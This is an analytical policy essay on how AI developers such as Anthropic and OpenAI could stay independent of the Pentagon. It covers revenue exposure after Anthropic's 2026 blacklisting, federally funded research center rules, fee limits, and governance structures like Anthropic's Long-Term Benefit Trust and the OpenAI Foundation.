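D is direct sales to defense agencies, C is sales to firms that sell to defense, and G is all other sales that depend on government permission, for example to release or export a model, import chips or connect a data center to the grid. Some sales could fit more than one category, so each should count only once.

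Direct sales were already larger than the agreement suggests. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, who projected that the company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue on Pentagon work alone. Defense agencies had been using the company's Claude Gov models through other firms' platforms since March 2025, which probably explains much of the difference.

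Sales to contractors are harder to count because contractors often use the same tools for defense work and other work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that defense contractors supply the government with products that integrate Claude or were built with its help. Hegseth's first announcement purported to bar every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyers later described a narrower ban on contractors using Claude in their work on Pentagon contracts. Even after that change, a company's lawyers could reasonably fear that the broader ban would apply.

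Suppose an engineering firm spends $1 million a year on Claude, a tenth of it on Pentagon projects. Under the narrow version, Anthropic loses $100,000. But the firm may decide that running two sets of tools, and proving to auditors that they never mix, is too much trouble. If it drops Claude everywhere, Anthropic loses the full $1 million. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. If many of them made the same choice, a small amount of defense work could put a large amount of ordinary revenue at risk.

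Rao tried to account for this in a larger estimate. The government's actions could cut 2026 revenue "by multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business, Rao told the court, after adjusting for how likely each customer was to take the broadest reading. This kind of estimate multiplies each customer's spending by the chance that it leaves, so a customer that spends $10 million and has a one in five chance of leaving would count as a $2 million loss. The figure was therefore an average over possible outcomes, and the worst case would have been higher. Anthropic's lawyer gave the court a range from hundreds of millions to multiple billions, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

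Published figures allow a rough comparison. In the table, "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million and "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the lowest amounts consistent with those phrases.

| What the government might affect | Amount | Share of Anthropic's run rate, end of 2025 | Share, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | up to $100 million a year | 1.1% | 0.12% |
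| All work for the Pentagon | at least $200 million | 2.2% | 0.25% |
| The whole business, allowing for customers that leave | at least $2 billion | 22% | 2.5% |
| Sales that depend on government permission | no published figure | unknown | unknown |

The third row is the one that mattered in March, when Anthropic had to decide whether it could accept the consequences of its refusal. The company risked losing about a fifth of its recent sales, and the agreement itself made up a negligible part of that amount.

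Anthropic had a reason to make these numbers large, since it was asking judges to find that it would suffer serious harm. A federal appeals court declined to suspend the designation, but it found that the company had documented "some potentially significant financial losses" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm during the case. In August, the judge in the separate California case wrote that the actions "threaten to cripple" Anthropic. No court has made a similar estimate for OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI also earns much of its money from individual ChatGPT subscribers, so sales to defense contractors are probably a smaller share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

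The last row of the table has no figures, but it may be the largest. 凤凰网 reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had to temporarily shut down its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US export-control directive. The directive cited national security authorities, and the report doesn't connect it to the dispute over military use. Still, it shows that one order can take a company's most advanced models offline. If those models had brought in a quarter of sales at October's rate, each week offline would have cost about $390 million, nearly twice the full value of the Pentagon agreement.

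A developer also has spending that it cannot easily cut when sales stop. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue run rate. It therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered, and its latest filing contains a warning that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Losing even a few percent of revenue can hurt a company with commitments this large. Anthropic also depends on officials for much of what it has ordered, because the chips may need export licenses and the data centers need power connections.

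### Whether commercial revenue makes it easier to refuse

The simple argument is that a company with other customers can walk away from one of them. Anthropic's record in 2026 supports this. It said no to the Pentagon in February and lost the agreement, and its revenue run rate then rose to $47 billion in May, $65 billion in July and $81 billion in October. A center that lost its sponsor would have to find another agency to sponsor it or close.

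The growth shows that Anthropic survived the penalty, but not what the company would have earned without it. Anthropic also did not face the full penalty. A California judge ordered a halt to part of the government's measures in late March, so many customers never had to decide whether to obey the broadest version.

The opposing argument is that each additional line of business gives the government another way to apply pressure. A center's sponsor has one strong source of leverage, the center's funding. Against Anthropic, officials used or threatened several kinds of pressure within a few days. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to take the model without the limits. Officials then cancelled the agreement, ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude, and told contractors to cut their ties with the company. A ban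 on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic could also have covered Google, which owns more than 10% of Anthropic and sells its own AI to the Pentagon.

Both arguments are partly right, and the formula above helps to show where each applies. If p is the chance that the government goes after contractors' purchases, and q the chance that it withholds permissions, then the expected cost of refusing is roughly

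D + pC + qG

As an invented example, let D be $0.2 billion, C $10 billion and G $40 billion, with a 10% chance of pressure on contractors and a 1% chance of withheld permissions. The expected cost is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4 = $1.6 billion, of which the Pentagon's own purchases are an eighth. More commercial revenue lowers this cost as a share of sales only if the new customers have little to do with defense and the new products need few permissions. A million new individual subscribers would probably make a developer freer to refuse, at least with respect to C, but a billion dollars of new sales to aircraft manufacturers would give the Pentagon more revenue to threaten.

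If all the Pentagon could do was stop buying, p and q would be zero and the simple argument would hold completely. So a developer's customer independence depends less on its revenue mix than on how far the government may lawfully go after a supplier refuses. Anthropic accepted from the start that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but objected to everything beyond that.

Customers can also push back on a developer's behalf. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, filed a brief complaining that the designation imposed urgent compliance costs on contractors. Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, as did OpenAI and Google staff acting in a personal capacity. Few outside businesses would suffer if a center's only sponsor dropped it.

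Some of a developer's strength comes from the quality of its product rather than its revenue. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he moved to blacklist Anthropic, and then required the company to keep serving the military for up to six more months. The Pentagon needed the product, at least for a while. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. To the extent that is true, a developer's skill protects it less.

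### A cap on defense revenue

If the worry is dependence on the Pentagon, a developer could promise, or a law could require, that defense sales never exceed some share of its revenue. Such a cap would reverse the 1967 criterion, which set a minimum for government money.

Almost any such cap would be too high to constrain the large developers. At 5% of revenue, Anthropic could sell the Pentagon about $4 billion a year and OpenAI $2 billion, forty and twenty times the yearly value of a July 2025 agreement. To constrain Anthropic today, a cap would have to be around 0.1%, and it would allow more Pentagon sales as the company grew. A cap on exposure would better address the real danger, but Anthropic would have to find out what its 300,000 business customers do for the Pentagon, and many of them would not say.

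The cap would be easy to enforce on direct sales. RAND's auditors already check and publish the federal share of its contract revenue, and an AI developer's auditors could do the same for its defense share. Sales through partners would need to count too, or a developer could stay under the cap by letting another company hold the contract. Someone outside the company would also need the power to act on a breach, so a promise in a policy document would not be enough.

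A cap would be meant to protect the developer from the government, so it also matters whether the government could waive it. The government could do so if the cap were only in purchasing regulations, and officials would be most tempted to waive it when they most wanted to buy. Putting the cap in the company's charter would be safer because the Pentagon cannot amend a charter, though shareholders usually can. Even a cap in the charter might not stop an order under the Defense Production Act, and only a statute could settle whether it would.

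Even a well-set cap would leave the largest threats in place. It limits D, but pressure on contractors and permissions works just as well against a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon. Like the ban on weapons work, a cap would also do little for commercial independence, because the developer would still be selling AI.

The cap makes the most sense for a young company that sells mainly to the military. If the Pentagon supplies 80% of its revenue, its dependence comes mainly from direct sales, and having to find other customers before taking more defense work would leave it better able to refuse a Pentagon request later. Such a company is also the least likely to agree to the cap, which would limit the business it was founded to build.

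## The ban on competing for contracts and the use of a separate unit

A ban on products or a cap on defense sales restricts a whole company, so it tends either to ruin the business or to change very little. The centers' rules also allow a narrower arrangement, in which a company runs a center as a separate unit, accepts the limits there, and carries on its other business as before. The ban on competing for contracts is the clearest example, because the regulation exempts the parent organization from it.

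### What the ban forbids and why

*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the FAR section that lists what an agreement must cover, bars a center from competing with outside organizations when a federal agency requests proposals. The only exception is a request for proposals to operate a center. A center may still answer questions that agencies ask before they buy, such as questions about its capabilities, unless its sponsor objects.

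The ban exists because a center can see confidential budgets and offers. Suppose the Army has set aside $40 million for a translation system, and a software company offered last year to build one for $36 million. A center that helped the Army plan its budget and checked the company's offer would know both numbers. It could bid $35 million and win without being better at translation. A promise of confidentiality would not solve this, because nobody can prove that an engineer who remembered the numbers ignored them when preparing the bid.

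The ban keeps the centers from competing with companies, but it doesn't open the centers' own work to companies. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the lack of competition for much of that work "is not justified", Gallo reports. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress told the Pentagon to review whether its technical advisers, including the centers, gained unfair advantages over competitors.

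Close access does not always come with so strict a ban. The Pentagon also sponsors 15 university affiliated research centers, which have similar long-term relationships with it and similar access to sensitive information, but are freer to compete for public and private research contracts.

The Defense Department makes a similar exception for three of its federally funded centers: Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and a communications and computing center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under a 1994 law, centers that work mainly as research laboratories may respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or the transfer of technology. These three did about $1.6 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, a third of the total at the department's ten centers. An AI center that built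 prototypes would probably have a good claim to the same exception, though the department's rules name only these three.

### Which text is in force

Since February 1, 2026, the Department of Defense has required its contracting officers to use the 2025 overhaul text instead of the codified text, under its memorandum *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The requirement stands until the department rescinds it or the new wording enters the regulation. The FAR Council has given no date for a final version of its proposed rule, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

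Schwabe's markup shows that the ban survives the overhaul with some changes of wording. The codified ban applies when an agency issues a "request for proposal", while the new one covers competition for "Federal contracts" generally, which seems broader. The new ban may not cover the special prototype agreements that the Pentagon used to buy frontier AI in July 2025, because these are not contracts as the regulation defines them. A center that bid for one would probably still break the separate rule against using its privileged access to compete with the private sector.

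The wording on parent organizations also changed. Under the codified text, the ban "is not required to be applied" to the parent's other business, so a sponsor could choose to extend it. Under the new text, it "does not apply" there. A sponsor can probably still negotiate a wider ban, because the regulation sets only the minimum contents of an agreement, but the FAR's wording no longer supports this. Under either version, an industrial firm such as an AI company may run a center while the rest of the firm bids for federal work.

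### The ban applied to a whole developer

A developer could survive the ban even without that exemption. Anthropic could no longer bid for federal contracts, but it could still sell Claude to its other customers, who provide nearly all its revenue. The ban would therefore cost a developer far less than a ban on commercial work.

The ban would mainly hurt the government. If it covered every leading developer, an agency that wanted a frontier model could not ask them for competing offers. It would have to pick one and award the work directly, as sponsors do with their centers, and it would lose the competition that helps keep prices down. The Pentagon would give up a working market to protect itself from bidders with inside knowledge. Only some parts of these companies have that knowledge, so the obvious answer is to restrict those parts.

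### Companies that already run centers

None of the Pentagon's ten centers has a commercial operator, but two large civilian-sponsored centers do. Honeywell, the industrial conglomerate, runs Sandia National Laboratories for the Energy Department through a separate company, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia. Leidos, a defense and technology contractor, runs the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research for the Department of Health and Human Services through Leidos Biomedical Research. Together the two centers did about $5.5 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, more than a sixth of the total for all 41 centers.

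At Sandia the separation is quite thorough. Staff work for the operating company, not for Honeywell's other divisions. The government owns the sites, and the Energy Department keeps a field office at each of its centers, where its own employees supervise daily operations. The government can also change the parent company. In 2017 Honeywell took Sandia over from Lockheed Martin, while the laboratory's staff and buildings largely stayed where they were. Because Sandia can keep working under a new parent, it is more separate than a unit that is distinct only on a company's organization chart.

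However, the Energy Department estimated in 2009 that competing a laboratory contract took about 18 months and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also found that new operators had mostly done no better than the old ones, though the possibility of losing the contract may itself have some effect.

Using a separate unit has not always kept the owner's interests out. In 2015 Sandia's previous operator, then a Lockheed subsidiary, paid nearly $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for an extension of its contract without competition, which would have kept the unit under Lockheed. A rule that only stops the center from bidding does not prevent such lobbying.

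Honeywell, the parent of the company that runs Sandia, also has a separate contract to operate the government-owned factory in Kansas City that makes many of the parts Sandia designs. The same parent is therefore involved in both design and manufacture, but it has less to gain from a design that needs more parts than an ordinary manufacturer would, because the government owns the factory and pays its costs.

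Critics disagree about whether the government supervises such arrangements too little or too much. Since the early 1990s congressional auditors have listed the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk for fraud, waste and abuse, and the listing still covers major contracts and projects at the agency that oversees Sandia. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that hundreds of site-office employees were regulating laboratory managers and directing research "by proxy". Both complaints may be fair. Enforcing the separation takes many officials, and for AI they would also have to understand the technology.

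Company ownership works as well as it does partly because the owner's main business has little to do with the center's work. Warhead research does little for Honeywell's jet engine and building controls businesses, and Sandia does not need Honeywell's products. Leidos, which sells technology services to health agencies, is closer to its center's field, but it doesn't sell cancer drugs. An AI developer would be running a center on the same subject as its main business.

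### A developer runs a center for the Army

Suppose a developer agrees to run a center for the Army with 200 staff and $100 million a year. The center would work out which intelligence tasks the Army can hand to AI, and build prototypes.

Current rules put several obstacles in the way of a new defense center, starting with Congress's yearly ban and the Pentagon's nonprofit requirement. Even if Congress dropped its ban, the department would still have to report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on a new center, under an older legal requirement included in *FAR Overhaul*. The Army would also have to publish a notice 90 days in advance and verify that existing sources, including the developer, could not do the work effectively. This section assumes that Congress passes a law removing these obstacles and that the developer puts the center in a nonprofit subsidiary.

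The center would need people who understand the latest models, and nearly all of them work for developers. If 150 of the 200 came from the parent, they would arrive knowing a good deal about its unreleased models and leave knowing the Army's plans. A strict rule could bar them from returning to the parent for two years, but the field moves so quickly that a specialist who spent several years away from frontier work would lose much of the expertise the Army wanted. Frequent rotation would keep the staff current, but each rotation would carry knowledge in both directions. A weapons engineer can spend a whole career at Sandia without this problem because most of the relevant knowledge is already there.

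Classified data is the easiest thing to keep from the parent. The center would work on the Army's classified network, the parent's ordinary employees would have no clearance to use it, and leaking the data would be a crime. These protections can still fail. Two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, and in 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, because of mishandled classified data and a laser accident. But the government has decades of practice at protecting classified data.

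Rivals' data is harder to protect because much of it is not classified. If the Army asked the center to compare its parent's model with Google's, the center would want Google's internal test results and perhaps details of how Google trained the model. The competition ban is supposed to make suppliers comfortable with this kind of access, but it would do little to reassure Google about giving data to a competitor's subsidiary if the parent could still bid for contracts. Google would probably supply only what any customer gets, so the center would have full information about its parent's model and only public information about the others.

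Model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, would mostly go from the parent to the center. The parent would copy its base model onto the Army's network, and the center would train the copy further on intelligence reports. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the Army would have to treat the adapted weights as classified too, and they could never go back to the parent. Each time the parent released a better base model, the center would have to repeat the training or fall behind.

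Money would cross the line even if nothing else did. Imagine that the center concludes, quite honestly, that 20,000 Army analysts would benefit from an AI assistant, and that the parent offers one at $50 a month for each analyst:

20,000 analysts × $50 × 12 months = $12 million a year

The center has complied with the ban because it has not bid for anything, but its advice has still brought its parent $12 million a year. The center would also pay the parent for the base model, and probably for computing, out of its own $100 million. Auditors could check that the price was fair, but they could not easily tell whether the center needed as much as it bought.

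Management poses a similar problem, because the parent would appoint the center's directors and could replace them. One rule in the yearly defense appropriations acts would help. It bars the Pentagon from funding a center if a member of the center's board also sits on the board of a profit-making company under contract to the department, unless the center has a conflict-of-interest policy that the department has approved. An AI developer with a Pentagon contract is such a company, so its directors could not also sit on the center's board without an approved policy. A parent could comply by appointing outsiders, but they would still owe their positions to the parent. How the parent pays its executives and what shares they hold would matter as well.

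### Whether the separation would hold

Such a center could probably keep its documents and data separate from its parent's. Its dependence on the parent's base model is a more serious problem, which better security would not solve. If the center's engineers concluded that another company's model would serve the Army better, they would have to advise the Army to abandon the model their own work was built on. Even an otherwise scrupulous center could find it hard to give that advice.

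The test that Sandia passed also shows the weakness of using a separate unit. If the Army wanted to give the center to another company, the staff, offices and classified data could move, but the base model would stay with the old parent, since no developer is likely to let a competitor take its most valuable asset. The FAR requires a sponsoring agreement to settle who owns the center's assets if the relationship ends, so the Army could ask at the outset for a permanent license to the weights. But models lose value quickly, and a license to this year's model would not cover the next one.

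The center could instead use several companies' models, which would make its advice more credible, but each supplier would then have to trust a competitor's subsidiary with its model weights. Models that anyone can download would avoid this problem, but they are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, and if the Army wanted only downloadable models, it would have little need for this parent company.

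Lessons that could improve the parent's model raise a different problem, because many of them are not secret. Suppose the center's engineers find that the model misreads tables in scanned reports, and that training it on thousands of artificial tables fixes this. An engineer who returns to the parent could pass on the fix just by suggesting artificial tables. No file would leave the Army's network and nothing classified would be disclosed, but the parent would improve its commercial product using work the Army paid for, and its rivals would not learn of the fix.

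Sharing lessons with the parent company could benefit the public, since laboratories such as Lincoln are supposed to pass new technology to industry and the public gains if AI models read tables correctly. But these laboratories are not supposed to pass technology only to their owners. A reasonable rule would let the center send a lesson to its parent only if it offered the same lesson to other developers. If the Army considered a lesson too sensitive to share with them, the parent would not get it either. Auditors could check the written record of such exchanges, but not informal conversations between former colleagues.

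The government could also ask a contractor that sells the results to other buyers to repay some of the development costs, an arrangement called recoupment. The codified FAR leaves recoupment to each agency's procedures unless a law requires it, and the overhaul text drops that provision. An agency can presumably still negotiate such a term, but putting a price on an idea about artificial tables would be nearly impossible.

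The separate unit has an advantage over the other rules on customer independence, because it restricts the adviser without taking away the parent's outside income. A developer that lost a $100 million center would see little effect on its finances and could refuse the Army nearly as easily as before.

The unit would be in a weaker position because a single sponsor would be its only source of income. The separation would also hurt the parent. Its usage policy might forbid certain military uses, but the people who could see those uses would be on the Army's side of the separation and barred from discussing them. If the parent learned of a forbidden use and wanted to withdraw its model, it would have to retrieve the weights from a network the Army controls. The government could also act against the parent, not only the unit. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, the supply chain risk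 designation applied to the whole company, and the rules on separate units would not have prevented that.

### The government divisions that developers already have

Developers already have teams that sell to the government, and Google has put its team in a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. Because these teams handle classified work, they are already separated in the ways that protect government secrets. The table compares them with Sandia and with the imagined Army center.

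| | Sandia under Honeywell | Imagined Army center | Developer's government division |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the unit bid against other companies? | No | No, unless the laboratory exception applies | Yes, winning contracts is its job |
| May the parent bid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where does the main technology come from? | Mostly the laboratory itself | The parent's base model | The parent's base model |
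| Who supervises daily work? | An Energy Department field office | The company and the Army | The company |
| Could the government give the unit to another owner? | Yes, and it did in 2017 | Only the staff, offices and data | No |

A developer's government division has no sponsoring agreement that sets its mission, and no sponsor has to review every five years whether it still needs the division. The centers' rules do not stop the division's staff from moving straight to the product team, or require the division to share with rivals what it learns from a military customer.

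The developers do get some of the access a center has, however, because the July 2025 agreements allow the Pentagon to share its AI plans and test questions with them. A center could not use such material to win the next contract, but the developers can bid for that contract, subject only to any conflict-of-interest terms the Pentagon writes into its agreements.

The Pentagon could add much of what is missing without chartering a center. An agreement could require the developer to keep separate accounts for its government division, name the staff who see the department's plans, and keep those staff off bids for a year or two. It could also require the developer to share general technical lessons with other suppliers. A developer would probably accept most of this, since it would cost little compared with its commercial revenue and the Pentagon could cancel the agreement if the developer cheated.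 But developers would resist giving the government the right to transfer the whole operation, including its technology, to someone else, a term that Sandia's owners accept.

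## Fees, profit and owners

Honeywell can earn a profit by running Sandia. The Pentagon allows only nonprofits and educational institutions to run its own centers, and it limits how much money they may keep.

### How a center earns money

The Pentagon reimburses a center's costs, such as salaries, rent and equipment, as long as federal rules allow them. It may also pay a fee, but the center has to show that it needs one.

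Under DoD's instruction, the contracting officer and the sponsor first decide whether any fee is appropriate. The center must explain what each part of the fee would pay for. Acceptable uses include buildings, equipment, ordinary business expenses that the government does not reimburse, and working capital, the cash that covers payroll until the government pays the center's bills. Every year the officer checks whether the center's explanation is still valid.

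Suppose a center spends $200 million a year and waits 45 days for each payment, so the government owes it about $25 million at any time. If the center borrows that amount at 6%, it pays $1.5 million a year in interest, which federal cost rules do not cover. If it also needs $1.5 million for equipment outside the contract, it can justify a fee of $3 million, or 1.5% of its costs. It cannot justify a higher fee by citing the difficulty or quality of its work.

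Pentagon negotiators often set an ordinary defense contractor's profit target with a formula called the weighted guidelines, which rewards technical difficulty, financial risk and investment in equipment. Normally the formula adds 17.5% of the value of the equipment the contractor uses on the job. A company that used $20 million of its own equipment would get $3.5 million for the equipment alone, which is more than the imagined center's entire fee. The Pentagon exempted centers from the formula in 1998 because their fees depend on need and a method based on risk does not suit them (Federal Register, 1998).

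Federal law separately caps the fee on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts at 15% of estimated cost for research and 10% for most other work. A center that cannot show much need for a fee gets far less than the cap, or nothing.

The Pentagon also requires a center to identify the retained earnings that came from defense work and plan how to use them, for example on independent research. Contracting officers consider these savings when they set the next fee, so a center that builds up a reserve weakens its case for more money.

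Congress adds limits in the yearly defense appropriations acts. A center may not use its fee to construct buildings away from military bases, to pay its share of projects funded by government grants, to cover contract overruns, or to make certain charitable gifts. The Pentagon cannot waive these limits, but it has more freedom to change its own fee rule. In March 2026 the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) moved that rule out of the defense purchasing regulation and into guidance, with nearly the same wording. The department can usually revise guidance without asking for public comment.

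These arrangements strengthen a center's commercial independence, because it gains little money from recommending an expensive program, but they weaken its independence from its main customer. An organization needs savings to survive a long dispute with its main customer, and here the customer influences how much the organization can save. Even RAND, which has many other clients, has savings that would last less than six months.

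### What nonprofit status adds

The Pentagon's pricing guidance defines a nonprofit as an organization with a purely charitable, scientific or educational purpose. The organization's earnings may not benefit any private shareholder or individual. It must also be exempt from income tax and must not lobby or take part in election campaigns.

A nonprofit has no investors expecting a return, and it cannot pay its staff in stock. An engineer at the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation who recommends a new satellite therefore has no shares in the employer that could rise in value. At an AI developer, the people who forecast how much AI the Pentagon will need often own shares in a company that sells it.

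A nonprofit still has reasons to grow. A larger one can pay its executives more, hire more researchers and spread its overhead across more projects. If the Army asks a study center whether a question needs five more years of research, the center has a reason to say yes even though nobody owns it. Congress caps the staff time the Pentagon buys from its centers, which suggests lawmakers do not count on nonprofit status to restrain growth. Nonprofit status also does not make a center less eager to please a sponsor that can end its agreement.

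A nonprofit can also serve commercial interests without making money itself. DoD's definition of commercial work covers this case because it includes work that adds to a client company's profit. The centers' impartiality thus depends at least as much on the ban on commercial work as on their parents' tax status.

### Limiting profit on defense contracts alone

No leading developer could become a nonprofit without repaying its investors or overcoming their opposition. A developer could, in principle, accept a fee limit on its defense contracts without limiting its profits on other work.

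Such a limit works only if the government knows the supplier's costs, which it usually doesn't when the Pentagon buys a commercial product. The two sides agree on a price, and the supplier keeps whatever is left after expenses. Under the Department of War's current rules, contracting officers may not demand cost data if enough sales of the same item to private buyers show that the price is reasonable. Developers have millions of such sales. Commercial products are also exempt from the rule that makes suppliers certify their costs on large contracts.

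Federal policy is moving further toward fixed prices. They have been the default under the government's purchasing rules since July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). The Defense Department now requires approval from the top of the agency for other kinds of contract worth $100 million or more. Research and development contracts are exempt, so the Pentagon could still pay a developer's costs plus a fee for custom research.

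Another problem is that the July 2025 agreements with the four developers were prototype agreements, which fall outside most of the purchasing rules. The Pentagon would have to negotiate a fee limit into each one. It is allowed to do so, but the developer could refuse.

Even with a developer's full cooperation, auditors would struggle to determine what a model costs. Suppose the Pentagon pays $100 million a year for a model that costs $50 million a year to run and support on its networks. The developer spent $5 billion to train the model, which it also sells to other customers. The Pentagon accounts for 0.12% of the developer's sales but 1% of its computing, because Pentagon analysts use the model heavily.

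| | Training cost divided by sales | Training cost divided by computing |
|---|---|---|
| Running and support | $50 million | $50 million |
| Pentagon's share of training | $6 million | $50 million |
| Total cost | $56 million | $100 million |
| Profit on a $100 million price | $44 million | none |
| Profit as a share of cost | 79% | 0% |

An accountant could defend either accounting method, and the developer would choose which one to use. The same contract would exceed any plausible fee limit under one method and comply under the other. A limit would be easier to apply to work that the developer does only for the Pentagon, such as the hours that cleared engineers spend adapting a model to a classified network.

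The limit would probably not change much anyway. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Presumably they hoped agencies would come to rely on the products and later pay full price, or that government use would impress other buyers. A fee limit would have permitted both offers. A developer willing to lose money on government work has a commercial interest in it that a profit limit would not remove. The limit might help customer independence slightly, because a developer has less to lose from ending a contract that earns it nothing.

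### A public purpose in the charter

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed who is in charge of pursuing profit and what else directors must consider, rather than limiting profit itself. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with securities regulators before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also consider the people the company's conduct affects.

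This duty makes it easier for directors to refuse a customer but doesn't require them to. If Anthropic's directors turn down a Pentagon contract, they can point to the company's purpose when shareholders complain about the lost money. If they accept it, they can argue that humanity benefits when democracies have the best AI. Delaware courts would probably let either decision stand, as long as the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally.

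Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue over this duty. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. A person harmed by a military system, or a citizen worried about surveillance, has no claim. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's account of its governance, acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders. So only shareholders can enforce the public purpose, and they may lose money when the company honors it.

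A company can also give up the form. Elon Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation until 2024, when it dropped the status.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to deal with this weakness. The trust holds a special class of shares that carry no right to profits but allow it to elect directors. The original plan let the trust elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

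The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. When Anthropic issued its final prospectus, four of the five positions were filled. No shareholder, regulator or customer has a vote on new trustees, so a defense official who disliked the trust's decisions could not replace the trustees.

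But the trust cannot veto a contract. It can elect and remove its directors, but Anthropic gives it no vote on general shareholder matters. The trustees also advise management, and under the 2023 plan they receive notice before the company takes certain major actions. To stop a defense deal, they would have to persuade or replace the directors. That would probably take too long in a dispute like the one in February 2026, when officials went from threats to a blacklisting within days.

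Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that vote only on limited matters, presumably including this one. The arrangement protects the company quite firmly from outside investors but less so from its own founders and staff.

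Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Two appointments in 2026 fit that description. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, and the trust put Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, on the board. Both have run large institutions under public scrutiny, which might help them withstand pressure from the government, but neither is known for work on AI or military ethics.

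The trust deserves little credit for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Its appointees first made up a majority of the board on April 14, when Narasimhan joined, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust. The trust and the founders' share can protect such a decision afterwards, since investors who think it cost too much cannot vote out most of the board. This protection strengthens customer independence, and the Pentagon cannot waive it because it rests on the company's charter. But the same directors could accept the Pentagon's terms next year, and investors who objected could not vote most of them out.

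In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, and neither the trust nor the public purpose stopped it. The decision concerned safety policy, not military contracts, but it suggests that the structure leaves management considerable discretion. The trust's appointees were still a minority in February, so a similar decision now would be a harder test of the trust.

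### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. In a restructuring in October 2025, it received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove all the directors. On paper this gives it more power than Anthropic's trust, which picks four of seven directors. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do directly.

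The foundation has closer ties to the business than the trust does. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so directors were largely supervising themselves. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will have more to give away if the company sells more AI, including to the Pentagon. Nonprofit status does not remove this interest, just as it does not remove a research center's interest in growing.

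OpenAI has stronger outside enforcers in the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. They negotiated conditions for the company's restructuring and can go to court if the foundation abandons its mission. The Pentagon has no authority over them and cannot waive state charity law. Of the arrangements developers have adopted, this comes closest to an obligation that a government customer cannot cancel. But the conditions mainly concern safety and the charitable mission, so they might not cover a dispute over whether the military may use a model for surveillance. A state official would also have to be willing to challenge the federal government over it.

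As far as the public record shows, the foundation has not refused or changed any defense work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and tightened the wording on surveillance days later, and both decisions appear to have come from management.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale to suppliers, according to Zinner. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months after September 30 total $70.7 billion, so the new money alone would cover about 20 months at that rate. Few government contracts are large enough to matter to a company with that much cash. A research center could never raise money this way, because it has no shares to sell.

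Public investors received little control in return. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. All the ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, slightly too little to outvote the founders.

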